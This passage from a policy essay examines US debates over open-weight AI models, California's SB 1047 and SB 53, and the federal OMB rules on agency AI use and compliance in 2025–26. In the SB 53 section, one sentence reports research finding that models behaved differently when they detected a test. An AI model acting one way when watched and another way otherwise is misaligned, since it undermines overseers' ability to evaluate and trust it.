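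Kapoor and colleagues answer part of this objection indirectly, through their definitions. They define existing risk as the risk without open models, so earlier open releases should not raise the baseline. An analyst would compare the twentieth open model with a world that had none. Closed models do raise the baseline, however. If closed chatbots have already made fraud easy, an equally capable open model will seem to add little risk, even though the public is much less safe than before either existed. The paper allows other baselines, so an analyst worried about this could measure risk from a fixed year, such as 2022.

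The objection applies more strongly to NTIA, whose third condition compares future open models with those already released. NTIA reasoned that nobody can recall the earlier models, so a restriction can only prevent the risk the next one adds. That reasoning is sound for deciding whether to restrict the next model, but it is a poor guide to how much to spend on defence, because defenders face the total risk. NTIA seems to have seen this problem. It warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute an unsafe open model, and the thresholds in its appendix measure who can build a weapon now, not how much the latest model contributed. Regular checks against such thresholds would catch a gradual rise in risk.

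Kapoor and Narayanan's later work suggests a different reply, which is to build resilience. They recommended this again in their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Resilience addresses the total risk that marginal analysis neglects, because the same defences work wherever an attack comes from. But this is reassuring only if somebody pays for the defences, and Kapoor and Narayanan had seen little federal effort on resilience.

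Researchers mostly study models that developers have already released, so, as NTIA acknowledged, the evidence that would justify restricting open weights may appear only after a dangerous model is out. In that case, a rule that requires evidence of marginal risk first would always take effect too late. NTIA proposed treating closed models as an early warning, since open models usually gain the same abilities later. It called the interval the "policymaking runway" and said the government should measure it.

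### How far behind are open models?

The comments NTIA received in 2024 gave different estimates of how long open models take to match leading closed ones. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, put the gap at about a year and a half. Unlearn.AI, a company, estimated six months to a year. Stability AI, which releases open models, argued that the gap was shrinking, since an open model had taken about 28 months to approach OpenAI's GPT-2 but only about eight to rival GPT-3.5. Meta said that no general estimate was possible.

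Recent estimates of the gap between open and closed models are shorter but no more exact. CNN's *Open vs. closed* (2026) reports that experts believe open models are "mere months behind" the most advanced closed ones, which agrees with Kapoor and Narayanan's estimate. The gap also varies by skill. In July 2026 the Chinese start-up Moonshot released Kimi K3, one of a wave of Chinese open models that The Straits Times described as rivalling the best American systems. But The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* put Kimi K3 well behind the leading Western models on tests of cybersecurity, the skill that most worries officials.

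Even the more generous of these estimates would leave the government little time. NTIA took nine months from Biden's order to its own report.

### From monitoring to exemption

In January 2025, a week before Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued an export rule that covered the weights of the most advanced closed models. It exempted open weights, along with closed models less capable than the best open one, since there is little point in restricting a model weaker than one anyone can download. This is marginal-risk reasoning, and the same department had published the NTIA report six months earlier, so the report may have influenced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule.

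The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 encouraged open models rather than just tolerating them. It left the decision to release weights to developers and asked the government to create a supportive environment, for example by improving academics' access to computing power. It cited the value of open models to start-ups, businesses and researchers, and the hope that American models would become the world's standard. Kapoor and colleagues had also listed benefits for innovation and science, but so had nearly everyone who favoured open models. The plan's passage on open models discusses competition and the models' benefits, not how much risk they add, so its agreement with Kapoor and colleagues is better described as coincidence.

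In June 2026 Trump signed an order that set up voluntary government reviews of the most advanced models before release. On 4 August officials told the leading AI companies at a closed meeting that open-weight models would be exempt, according to *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). The Straits Times reported that the exemption also covered Chinese models. Most of the details come from unnamed sources, since the White House did not plan to publish the framework. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), citing American press reports, added that officials might still review open models if their abilities improved sharply.

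The exemption fits a marginal-risk argument, because an open model that trails the closed ones may add little to what attackers can already do. But no official is reported to have used that argument. Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, said that open-source AI had a "tremendous role" and that a regulatory regime would strangle innovation. Many large technology firms had also backed an open letter against regulating open weights, and most of them had a business interest in open models, as The Decoder noted. OpenAI signed the letter even though, according to the New York Times, it and Anthropic were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei, who wanted mandatory reviews of both open and closed models, lost the argument over the exemption.

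The administration's support for open models has limits. According to The Decoder, the White House was considering bans on particular Chinese models on national security grounds, which it preferred to a blanket ban. In August 2026 the White House also published a list of 15 technologies critical to national security that included cryptocurrency but not open-weight AI (Stan, 2026, *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI*).

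The government has followed only one of the two parts of NTIA's advice, by letting developers publish weights freely. NTIA also wanted the government to decide which models should undergo testing before their weights became public, and to publish the results as far as possible. The 2026 framework provides for testing closed models, which could serve as the early warning NTIA had in mind. But it exempts open-weight models, which nobody can recall once they are released, and officials may never publish the framework itself.

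## What did academic critics change in California's frontier AI law?

California's legislators credited a group of academics in the text of Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), whereas officials in Washington cited no scholar when they exempted open models. SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires developers of frontier models to disclose how they manage catastrophic risk. A year earlier, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, a stricter bill by the same author, Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Fei-Fei Li opposed SB 1047, then co-led the group whose advice Wiener used for SB 53.

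### What SB 1047 required

Both houses passed the final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) in late August 2024. It applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million, and to anyone who spent more than $10 million fine-tuning such a model (training it further) with at least 3×10²⁵ operations.

Wiener wanted these developers to prevent "critical harm", which meant mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. It also covered damage on that scale by a model that, with little supervision, did something that would be a crime if a person did it. The definition left out harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere. In their *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, the bill's supporters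 described this as counting only marginal risk, so Wiener had already adopted a simple form of the comparison that Kapoor and colleagues proposed.

A developer's duties came in three stages.

1. Before training, it had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down promptly, and publish a written safety protocol, with trade secrets removed.
2. Before release, it had to test whether the model could cause or materially enable a critical harm, keep the results, and take reasonable care to build safeguards. It could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk.
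3. After release, it had to hire an independent auditor every year from 2026, send the state attorney general a signed statement of compliance, and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

The attorney general could sue developers who broke these rules, and courts could award damages or order a company to change its conduct. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the company could also face a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, or up to 30% for a repeated violation. Developers did not need a licence, a point that Hinton, Bengio, Russell and the legal scholar Lawrence Lessig stressed when they called the bill "the bare minimum" for effective regulation in their *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* (2024).

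### Li's objections

The academics wrote that letter a day after Li had criticized the bill in Fortune. In *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm...*, Li (2024) predicted that the bill would hurt start-ups, universities and the public sector, which were already behind the technology giants. She said she supported AI legislation in general and offered to work with Wiener on a better bill.

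Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill, SB 1047, would make the original developer liable when somebody else misused a model, although no developer can foresee every use. Gary Marcus replied in an open letter, *Dear Fei-Fei*, that developers only had to take reasonable precautions against a short list of very serious harms, and that companies had already promised much of this voluntarily. The bill was narrower than Li implied, and its $100 million threshold would have excluded the "budding coders" she worried about. But she had a point about later modifications. The original developer had to consider in its tests how other people might alter the model, while anyone who fine-tuned it for less than $10 million had no duties. A company that published its model's weights would therefore have kept some responsibility for versions it could not see or recall.

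Li also wrote that the shutdown requirement, which she called a "kill switch", would devastate open-source development, because programmers would hesitate to build on a model that might disappear. The text the legislature passed doesn't support this, because it required a full shutdown only of models and modified versions that the developer controls, so a copy on somebody else's computer was exempt. The journalist Garrison Lovely called her claim false in *With Newsom’s Veto, Big Tech Beats Democracy*.

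Li's argument about universities was less direct. She acknowledged that academic models fell below the bill's threshold, but feared that better public funding would one day push them over it. That would require a university to spend more than $100 million on a single model. It seems more likely that a company like Meta would have kept its model weights private for fear of a lawsuit, leaving students and researchers with less to study. Li asked for more public investment in academic AI but did not mention that the bill would have started planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster meant partly for researchers.

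Li was most alarmed that the bill did nothing about bias or deepfakes. Critics focused on present harms could have made the same accurate point, but Li used it to defend start-ups and open models. Wiener had never meant the bill to cover every danger, and Newsom signed more than a dozen other bills on specific AI risks in the month before he vetoed it.

Legislators softened SB 1047 over the summer. They removed its only criminal penalty, which was for lying in an official statement. They also dropped a proposed Frontier Model Division, described in a California State Assembly analysis, and left a nine-member board to approve an existing agency's regulations. But they moved the first compulsory audits up from 2028 to 2026. The exemption for cheap fine-tuning met part of Li's complaint, but Anthropic and other companies had also pressed for changes, and nobody in the legislature is known to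 have credited her, so her influence on the amendments is plausible at most.

### Ng's campaign

Andrew Ng campaigned against SB 1047 in his newsletter during 2024, arguing that governments should regulate applications rather than the underlying technology. He compared a model to an electric motor, which a manufacturer can put into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He thought it would make little sense to hold the motor's maker responsible for the bomb, and that a model's safety likewise depends on what people build with it. He therefore considered it a basic mistake to make model developers liable for misuse, however carefully Wiener drafted the details.

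The comparison is useful but incomplete. The maker of a motor canneasily prevent it from powering a bomb, but an AI developer can test a model for knowledge of nerve agents and train it to refuse questions about them. This training is imperfect, and people can undo it in open-weight models, so Ng's argument is strongest for those models. It is weaker for a model that runs only on the developer's own servers, where the developer can watch for misuse and stop it.

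### Pelosi, the companies and the veto

On 26 August Fortune (2024) reported that eight members of Congress had urged Newsom to veto the bill. Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, also opposed it, calling it "well-intentioned but ill informed". According to Lovely, both the members' letter and Pelosi's statement prominently cited Li's article, and Pelosi described Li as California's top AI academic. The article's influence is therefore documented.

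However, this influence was over people who had no vote on the bill. Pelosi may also have made up her mind before looking for an authority to cite. She had a possible personal motive, because Wiener was interested in her seat in Congress and her daughter might have run against him. The California Chamber of Commerce also helped Li reach readers by promoting her article the next day in *‘Godmother of AI’ Warns SB 1047 AI Bill Restricts Innovation*.

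Companies and investors had begun opposing the bill earlier. In July, Fortune (2024) described open letters against it from Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator, which funds very young start-ups, and Wiener's public reply to what he called "inaccurate, inflammatory statements". The Nation (2024) reported in mid-August that none of the major AI companies supported the bill and that Google and Meta had taken unusually strong positions against it. Lovely pointed out that Andreessen Horowitz had backed Li's start-up, World Labs, and that neither Li's article nor the congressional statements mentioned this.

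The state Senate had passed an early version of the bill by 32 votes to 1, so the governor was the opponents' best remaining hope. Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, named no outside expert, and gave three main reasons:

- The bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialised ones might prove just as dangerous.
- It ignored whether anyone was using a system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data.
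- It did not rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading.

Li and Newsom both considered the bill's threshold arbitrary, but she thought it might one day catch too many developers, whereas he complained that it missed dangerous models. He did not mention the shutdown requirement, open-source software, academic research or liability for misuse, which took up most of her article. His complaint about high-risk settings sounds closer to Ng's argument. But many of the bill's opponents distinguished high-risk uses from others, and European legislators had already built a law around that distinction, so the similarity is weak evidence that Ng persuaded him.

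Newsom also disagreed with the sceptics on one important matter, telling the legislature that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting and that safety protocols "must be adopted".

The best evidence that Newsom valued Li's judgement is that, on the day of the veto, he named her as a leader of an effort to develop guardrails (California Governor's Office, *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI*, 2024). The other leaders were Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court who heads the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Jennifer Tour Chayes, a dean at the University of California, Berkeley. Li had access to Newsom and her article appeared before his decision, so her influence on the veto is plausible. The companies' influence is at least as plausible. Newsom began his argument by noting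 that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and Hinton and Bengio, who are equally eminent academics, had supported signing the bill. If Li had kept quiet, Newsom would still have faced the same companies and probably much the same pressure from his own party.

### The working group

The new group gave Li a more direct way to shape policy. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment were the lead writers. The other contributors included Deborah Raji, the auditor of face-analysis systems who had spoken at Schumer's first forum. Narayanan, Bengio and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, reviewed the draft, though that does not mean they endorsed it. The group published the draft on 18 March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, mostly from universities, companies and advocacy groups.

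The final version of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* appeared on 17 June. In it, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) took no position on any particular bill, but advised policymakers to base their thinking on marginal risk, citing NTIA's report. This is a documented case of the academics' idea being taken up, though an easy one, since Bommasani had helped develop it.

They made recommendations in four areas.

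The academic critics wanted companies to publish more about their data sources, their safety and security practices, their testing before release, and what happens once people use their models. An index had scored 14 major developers an average of 31% for openness about how they reduce risks and 15% for openness about the effects of their models.

**Outside evaluation.** Independent researchers are more numerous and varied than a company's own staff, and have no contract with it to lose. But companies' terms of service often forbid safety research, so these researchers risk losing their accounts or being sued. Bommasani and colleagues recommended a legal "safe harbor" for them, like the protection that people who look for security flaws already have.

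They proposed an incident reporting system like the ones for aircraft accidents and vaccine side effects. Developers would have to report certain events, and users could do so voluntarily. The government would begin with a narrow list of harms, so that important reports did not get lost among trivial ones, and expand it as officials learned more.

The California Report on Frontier AI Policy distinguished four kinds of threshold for deciding whom a rule covers, based on the developer's size, the model's cost, what the model can do, and how many people it affects. The report cautioned against ordinary measures of company size because a fairly small firm such as DeepSeek can build an influential model. It described computing power as most useful for initial screening, and quoted Alondra Nelson and her co-authors on why a single measure would not be enough.

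Between the March draft and the June final report, Bommasani and colleagues strengthened their criticism of thresholds based on computing power alone and added a discussion of free speech, since the US Constitution limits the government's power to force companies to publish information. They also added new evidence about catastrophic risk. OpenAI had said its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats, and Anthropic had put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that they were needed. Researchers had also found models that behaved differently when they detected a test, which Bommasani and colleagues described as harmless so far but a possible sign of future trouble. The final report, co-led by one of the best-known opponents of SB 1047, therefore took loss of control more seriously than the draft had.

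### From the report to SB 53

Wiener introduced SB 53 in early 2025 as a short bill about whistleblowers and CalCompute. He added most of its disclosure rules after the final report came out. The table compares the vetoed bill, the report and the new law.

| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | The working group's report | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Computing power only as a first filter; caution about company size | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heaviest duties for developers with revenue over $500 million |
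| Harm | Mass casualties, or $500 million of damage | No threshold; judge marginal risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident |
| Publication | Safety protocol | Data, safety, security, testing and effects | Safety framework and summaries of risk assessments from large developers; basic facts from the rest |
| Outside evaluation | Yearly independent audit | Independent testing, with legal protection for researchers | No audit; large developers disclose how far outsiders took part |
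| Incident reports | From developers, within 72 hours | Compulsory for developers, voluntary for users | From developers, within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; the public may report too |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controls | No recommendation | None |
| Whistleblowers | Employees, contractors and unpaid advisers | Consider contractors, and dangers that break no law | Employees who work on the most serious risks |
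| Duty of care | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | No recommendation | None |
| Penalties | Up to 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, for violations that cause harm or imminent danger | No recommendation | Up to $1 million per violation, for large developers |
| Updating the definitions | A state agency, every year | Be able to change the measure as well as the number | A state department advises; the Legislature decides |
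| CalCompute | Plan for a public cluster | Not covered | Plan for a public cluster |

There is unusually good evidence that the working group influenced SB 53. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the legislature wrote that the group had "recommended sound principles for policy in artificial intelligence". A California State Assembly analysis described the bill as an attempt to implement the recommendations in the group's report, and as "much narrower" than SB 1047. When Newsom signed the bill, Wiener thanked him for convening the group, and the California Governor's Office (2025) published a joint statement by Li, Cuéllar and Chayes.

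Wiener needed the signature of the governor who had commissioned the report, so his citation of it may have been partly a courtesy. But some details of SB 53 also match the report. SB 1047 had required only developers to report incidents, and SB 53 lets the public do so too, as the report had recommended.

Other parts of the law depart from the report. Bommasani and colleagues called outside assessment essential, but SB 53 does not require audits or give researchers a safe harbor. They warned against judging developers by ordinary company size, though they allowed that a revenue threshold could make sense to protect start-ups. The law reserves its heaviest duties and its fines for companies with large revenues. They also wanted the state to be able to revise its thresholds easily, but the final bill removed the attorney general's power to do this and left changes to the Legislature, according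 to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. The academics' advice cannot explain where the law is weaker than they recommended. Resistance from companies and the risk of another veto are likelier causes.

SB 53 addressed some of Li's objections to SB 1047 but not others. It has no shutdown requirement and no duty of care, so developers of open models no longer have to fear the liability she described. But it still uses the computing threshold she called arbitrary, and it still covers only catastrophic risk, leaving bias and deepfakes to other laws. SB 1047's supporters kept that focus but lost most of the bill's means of enforcement. Much of what remains, such as the published safety plan, incident reports and whistleblower protection, was already in SB 1047.

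### Evidence first, or rules first?

Newsom had demanded that regulation rest on "empirical evidence and science", and scholars were already arguing about what that meant. In 2025 the journal Science published an article on evidence-based AI policy by 20 scholars, including Li, Cuéllar, Chayes, Narayanan, Nelson and Venkatasubramanian. They thought policy should be guided by evidence but should also help produce it faster, for example by making companies disclose more. The first author, Bommasani, and his colleagues relied on the article in the California report.

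Three computer scientists, Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, had already criticised the slogan in February 2025. They argued that if governments set the standard of proof too high, they will neglect risks that are hard to study. Demands for more evidence helped tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil-fuel companies in the 1980s delay regulation, and in both cases the companies held much of the evidence themselves. The researchers concluded that governments should first make rules that bring evidence about AI into the open.

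The California report contains much of the critics' case and is closer to the Science article than its tone suggests. Bommasani and colleagues discussed how tobacco companies suppressed research and how energy companies documented climate risks internally. They added that people do not need to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies publish far more about safety than tobacco companies ever did. The final report kept the comparison but added a warning that the motives might differ.

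Both sides support disclosure, and disagree mainly about what to do while the evidence is incomplete. Bommasani and colleagues reported that some experts thought the worst dangers were decades away, while others thought society-wide harm could come within months. Hinton and Bengio wanted companies to have a legal duty of care in the meantime. A critic of SB 1047 could answer that such a duty has drawbacks too, and that a poorly targeted rule is hard to remove once companies have adapted to it.

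SB 53 follows the Science article in collecting evidence first, but it doesn't specify what evidence would justify stricter rules. Narayanan and Kapoor had advised governments to decide this in advance. Until California does, a company that dislikes a new proposal can always argue that the state should wait for more evidence.

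## What did rights-based critics win in US federal policy, and what survived 2025?

Fei-Fei Li advised California from outside the government, but in Washington, researchers who study algorithmic discrimination took government jobs. Alondra Nelson and Suresh Venkatasubramanian both worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president. Peter Haas had argued that networks of experts gain lasting influence by taking such jobs. Their case is a good test of his claim because a hostile administration later rewrote the policies that grew out of their work.

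### The Blueprint

OSTP announced in October 2021 that it would clarify the rights people should have against data-driven technologies, according to EPIC's *White House Releases Long-Awaited “AI Bill of Rights” Document* (2022). On 4 October 2022, it released the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which has five principles. Nelson, then a deputy director of the office, said at the launch that the Blueprint should help Americans "expect better and demand better from their technologies", as MeriTalk's *White House Issues Blueprint for AI Bill of Rights* reported.

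- **Safe and effective systems.** Nobody should have to rely on a system that is dangerous or does not work.
- **Protection from algorithmic discrimination.** Designers should build and use systems in an equitable way.
- **Data privacy.** People should have a say in how others use data about them.
- **Notice and explanation.** People should know when an automated system is in use and how it contributed to a decision about them.
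- **Human alternatives.** People should be able to opt out where appropriate, and to reach a person who can put a mistake right.

OSTP defined algorithmic discrimination as "unjustified different treatment or impacts disfavoring people" because of race, sex, age, disability or another legally protected trait. By including impacts, the office covered systems that nobody designed to discriminate. A lender's software might have no data on an applicant's race but still rely on a postcode that closely tracks it. EPIC noted that designers should therefore use representative data and guard against such proxies.

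The Blueprint was only advice. Civil rights groups welcomed it and immediately asked for more, as The Nexus of Privacy's *White House Releases a "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights"* recorded. ReNika Moore of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) wanted "no loopholes or carve-outs", and EPIC asked the administration to ensure the government's own systems met the Blueprint's goals, which Biden could do without Congress.

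### The 2023 executive order

Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 also dealt with catastrophic risk. Any company training a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations had to report to the government on its training, security and safety test results. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report the clusters too. These requirements closely match the Future of Life Institute's pause letter, which had asked governments to track both highly capable systems and large pools of computing power. The letter plausibly influenced the requirements, but leading AI companies had already promised the White House in July 2023 that they would test their models and share information about risks, so they had little reason to resist.

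The civil rights provisions came from a different set of people. Biden asked agencies to address discrimination by algorithms in housing, public benefits and criminal justice, and told the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to write binding rules for the government's own AI. He listed practices the rules should include, such as public consultation, checks for discrimination, notice, and human review of decisions that go against someone. The order attributes these practices to the Blueprint and to a risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), so the influence is documented. Nelson had left the government that February, so it did not depend on her presence.

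Neither part of the order displaced the other. The order also included the consultation on open weights that led to NTIA's report. Even the AI Now Institute, a critic of the attention paid to extinction, called the order and the budget office's guidance "bright spots" because they used the government's own buying and use of AI to hold developers to account.

### How the 2024 memo worked

OMB published its draft rules two days after the order and received 208 written submissions in about a month, according to its *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024). It released the final version, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), usually known as M-24-10, on 28 March 2024. Agencies applied it in five steps.

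1. The agency listed its uses of AI at least once a year and published the list. The Defense Department and the intelligence agencies did not have to do this.
2. It decided which uses were "rights-impacting". These were uses where the AI's output was "a principal basis" for a decision about a particular person or organisation, with a legal or similarly significant effect on civil rights, equal opportunity or access to essential services. A parallel category covered safety.
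3. It checked the use against a list of purposes that OMB presumed to affect rights, such as identifying criminal suspects, screening job applicants and deciding who gets benefits. An agency's chief AI officer could overturn the presumption, but only after a documented risk assessment, and had to tell OMB within 30 days.
4. It put a set of minimum practices in place by 1 December 2024 or stopped using the system.
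5. If it could not comply in time, it could ask OMB for one extension of up to a year. The chief AI officer could also waive a practice that would increase risk overall or create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The agency had to publish a summary of each waiver and the reason for it.

Nine of the minimum practices applied to all covered systems. They included an impact assessment, a test in realistic conditions, a review by people who had not built the system, and continued monitoring. OMB added six more for systems that affected rights. Agencies had to check for discrimination before use and monitor for it afterwards, consult affected communities, tell people when AI had contributed to a decision against them, offer human review, and let people opt out where practicable. One White House example, reported by DataGuidance, was that travellers could decline facial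 recognition at airport security.

A tool that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had used since February 2019 illustrates the steps. FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* describes the "Hurricane Score" as a rating from one to five for noncitizens living in the community while their immigration cases proceed. A higher score means the person seems more likely to disappear.

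OMB's list of presumed rights-impacting uses included risk assessments related to immigration or detention status, so the memo covered the Hurricane Score unless ICE's parent department, Homeland Security (DHS), could show otherwise. To keep using the score, officials had to explain what it achieved that other methods did not, show that the data behind it suited the purpose, test it under working conditions, and have an office that had not developed it review the results. They also had to find out whether it was less accurate for some groups than others, and whether an apparently neutral fact about a person stood in for a protected trait. If they could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the score in decisions.

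If the score had led to a decision against someone, the agency would also have had to tell him, give him a way to contact it and, where practicable, have a human reconsider the decision. OMB allowed exceptions where the law or an active investigation made notice impractical. Officials might also have argued that an ICE officer made each decision and the score was not its principal basis, but the chief AI officer would have had to defend that position in writing. The person could not have sued to enforce any of this, because OMB stated that the memo gave the public no rights.

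The ACLU praised the broad definition and the publication of waivers, and called on policymakers to fill the remaining gaps. The largest were the exemptions for intelligence agencies and for AI inside national security systems. The practices were also in force for only four months. They became compulsory on 1 December 2024, seven weeks before Biden left office, and the next administration replaced them on 3 April 2025. A system with a full one-year extension never had to meet them.

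### What the 2025 memo kept

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, which ended the reporting duty for the largest models. Three days later he signed a replacement aimed at removing barriers to American leadership in AI. It left the agency rules in place but gave OMB 60 days to revise them. OMB's revision, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), known as M-25-21, merged the categories for rights and safety into one, called "high-impact", and reduced fifteen minimum practices to seven, partly by combining them.

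| Duty | M-24-10 (March 2024) | M-25-21 (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Presumption that a listed use is covered | If AI controls or "significantly influence[s]" the outcome | If AI is a principal basis for the decision |
| Overturning the presumption | Chief AI officer only, after a documented risk assessment | Another official may do it, with written notice to the chief AI officer |
| Impact assessment | Yes, with special attention to underserved communities | Yes, with costs, effects on civil rights and the signature of whoever accepts the risk |
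| Testing before use | In realistic conditions | Yes, reflecting expected real-world outcomes |
| Independent review | Yes | Yes, by someone inside the agency |
| Monitoring | Continuous, with a human review and new tests every year | Continuous, with periodic human review where feasible |
| Discrimination | Test for disparities between groups, look for proxies, reduce harmful bias | Describe data on protected groups where relevant; plan to reduce harms such as unlawful discrimination |
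| Consultation | Consult affected communities | Let users and the public send feedback, where appropriate |
| Notice to people affected | Yes | No general duty |
| Human review and appeal | Yes, where practicable | Yes, when appropriate |
| Opting out | Yes, where practicable | Only from pilots, when possible |
| Pilots | No general exemption | Exempt if small, short and certified |
| Waivers | Yes, with published reasons | Yes, with published reasons |
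| Deadline | 1 December 2024, with extensions | 3 April 2026 |

The new administration left more in place than its public statements suggested. OMB kept the central test almost word for word, including "principal basis" and the list of "legal, material, binding" effects. Agencies still had to assess, test and monitor their riskiest systems, offer appeals, and stop using any system that did not comply. A new requirement that the person accepting the risk sign for it could make it easier to identify who was responsible for a failure.

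Most of what OMB dropped concerned unequal treatment. The 2024 memo required agencies to compare a system's accuracy across demographic groups even if nobody had complained. M-25-21 refers to unlawful discrimination but does not require this comparison, so an agency may never learn that its tool fails one group more often. Dropping the notice requirement also weakens the right to appeal. Under the 2025 memo, a person with a high Hurricane Score could still ask for a human review, but the agency no longer had to tell them that the score had played a part.

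The AI Now Institute wrote that the Trump administration's memos "do little to impose accountability". Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the Center for Democracy & Technology, told FedScoop that the new memo had largely retained the old one's risk practices. Anex-Ries better describes how agencies must check whether their systems work, but AI Now is more accurate about the protections the Blueprint's supporters cared about most.

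Credit for what remained is harder to assign. OMB based M-25-21 partly on the AI in Government Act of 2020, which requires it to issue guidance, and on an order about trustworthy AI that Trump signed near the end of his first term. Some rules would therefore have existed without Nelson or Venkatasubramanian. But the definitions and many of the procedures in M-25-21 clearly come from M-24-10. Where the 2024 memo recommended the Blueprint as a source of further good practice, the 2025 memo refers only to Trump's own orders, so the academics' influence on the surviving rules is plausible but no longer documented.

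### The order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, Trump signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. It required agencies to buy only large language models that put truth first and stayed ideologically neutral. He gave diversity, equity and inclusion as the main example of an ideology that distorts models, and listed unconscious bias and systemic racism among its concepts. Contracts were to make suppliers pay to remove any model that broke the rules.

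AI Now had praised the Biden administration for using federal purchasing to influence how companies build AI. Trump's order used the same power against ideas close to those in the Blueprint. It had a limited effect on the rules for high-impact AI because it covers language models, not tools that score or identify people. It is more likely to affect developers. A company that adjusts a model because the model keeps describing engineers as men may now have to persuade a federal customer that the change corrected an error and did not impose a view.

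### The April 2026 deadline

In their 2025 inventories, 56 federal agencies reported 3,611 uses of AI, more than twice the total of the year before, according to FedTech's *Amid Historic Staffing Lows, AI Augments Federal Workers* (2026). Each agency had to make its high-impact systems comply with the new rules by 3 April 2026 or stop using them.

FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and published the answers in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. The Department of Veterans Affairs gave the most convincing reply. It had filled in the required information for 90 high-impact systems, including some that help doctors review colonoscopies and breast scans, and had withdrawn four others from use. The Labor Department reported that it had paused or ended every use that fell short of the requirements. NASA said its only high-impact system had proper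 safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was unfinished. The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services did not reply and had published no update.

Some agencies exempted systems from the required practices by reclassifying them. The Environmental Protection Agency decided that a records management system was no longer high-impact, and the Energy Department did the same with two Microsoft office assistants. These changes may well have been right, since software that drafts emails seldom decides anything about a person. Reclassification is more worrying when the system is plainly sensitive. In the DHS update, published only in July 2026, Customs and Border Protection downgraded a mobile identity tool for travellers without giving a reason and deleted the safety information it had previously entered. ICE reclassified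 its licence-plate tracking system as a pilot, which could exempt it from the practices, although DHS said the system had been operational since September 2025.

ICE retired the Hurricane Score without explaining why publicly. The timing makes it plausible that the rules contributed, but Valerie Wirtschafter of the Brookings Institution guessed that the tool had not helped officers as intended. ICE also retired a tool that screened job applicants' résumés, which it had introduced only in January.

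Law enforcement has the weakest compliance record. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) found that the FBI disclosed nine high-impact systems in January 2026 and had completed none of the required practices for any of them. The Justice Department, which oversees the FBI, then missed the April deadline. In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* (2026) that DHS and ICE had failed to meet even the Trump administration's minimal transparency standards.

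The problem at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) was poor records. The Treasury's inspector general for tax examined five high-impact systems that help the IRS choose its workload. Two had no documented impact assessment, and four had no record of data quality tests, although staff said they had checked the data. The IRS agreed to finish its assessments by November 2026, seven months after the deadline. Its research managers said the Treasury had still not told them how to apply the memo, according to ExecutiveGov's *TIGTA Recommends IRS Improve AI Risk Documentation* (2026).

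In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management narrowed the rules in practice without changing them. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to screen applicants for federal jobs is high-impact, but the office advised agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably does not qualify, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026). M-25-21's phrase "principal basis" leaves room for that reading, because an agency can almost always point to a human manager who made the final choice. If other agencies adopt this reading, few systems will remain in the high-impact category.

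The weakness in both memos was that each agency classified its own systems, granted its own waivers and reported on its own progress. OMB did not publicly punish agencies that missed the April deadline. Anex-Ries pointed out that agencies had been working on such practices since March 2024, so the change of president does not explain why they were late.

### Colorado and other states

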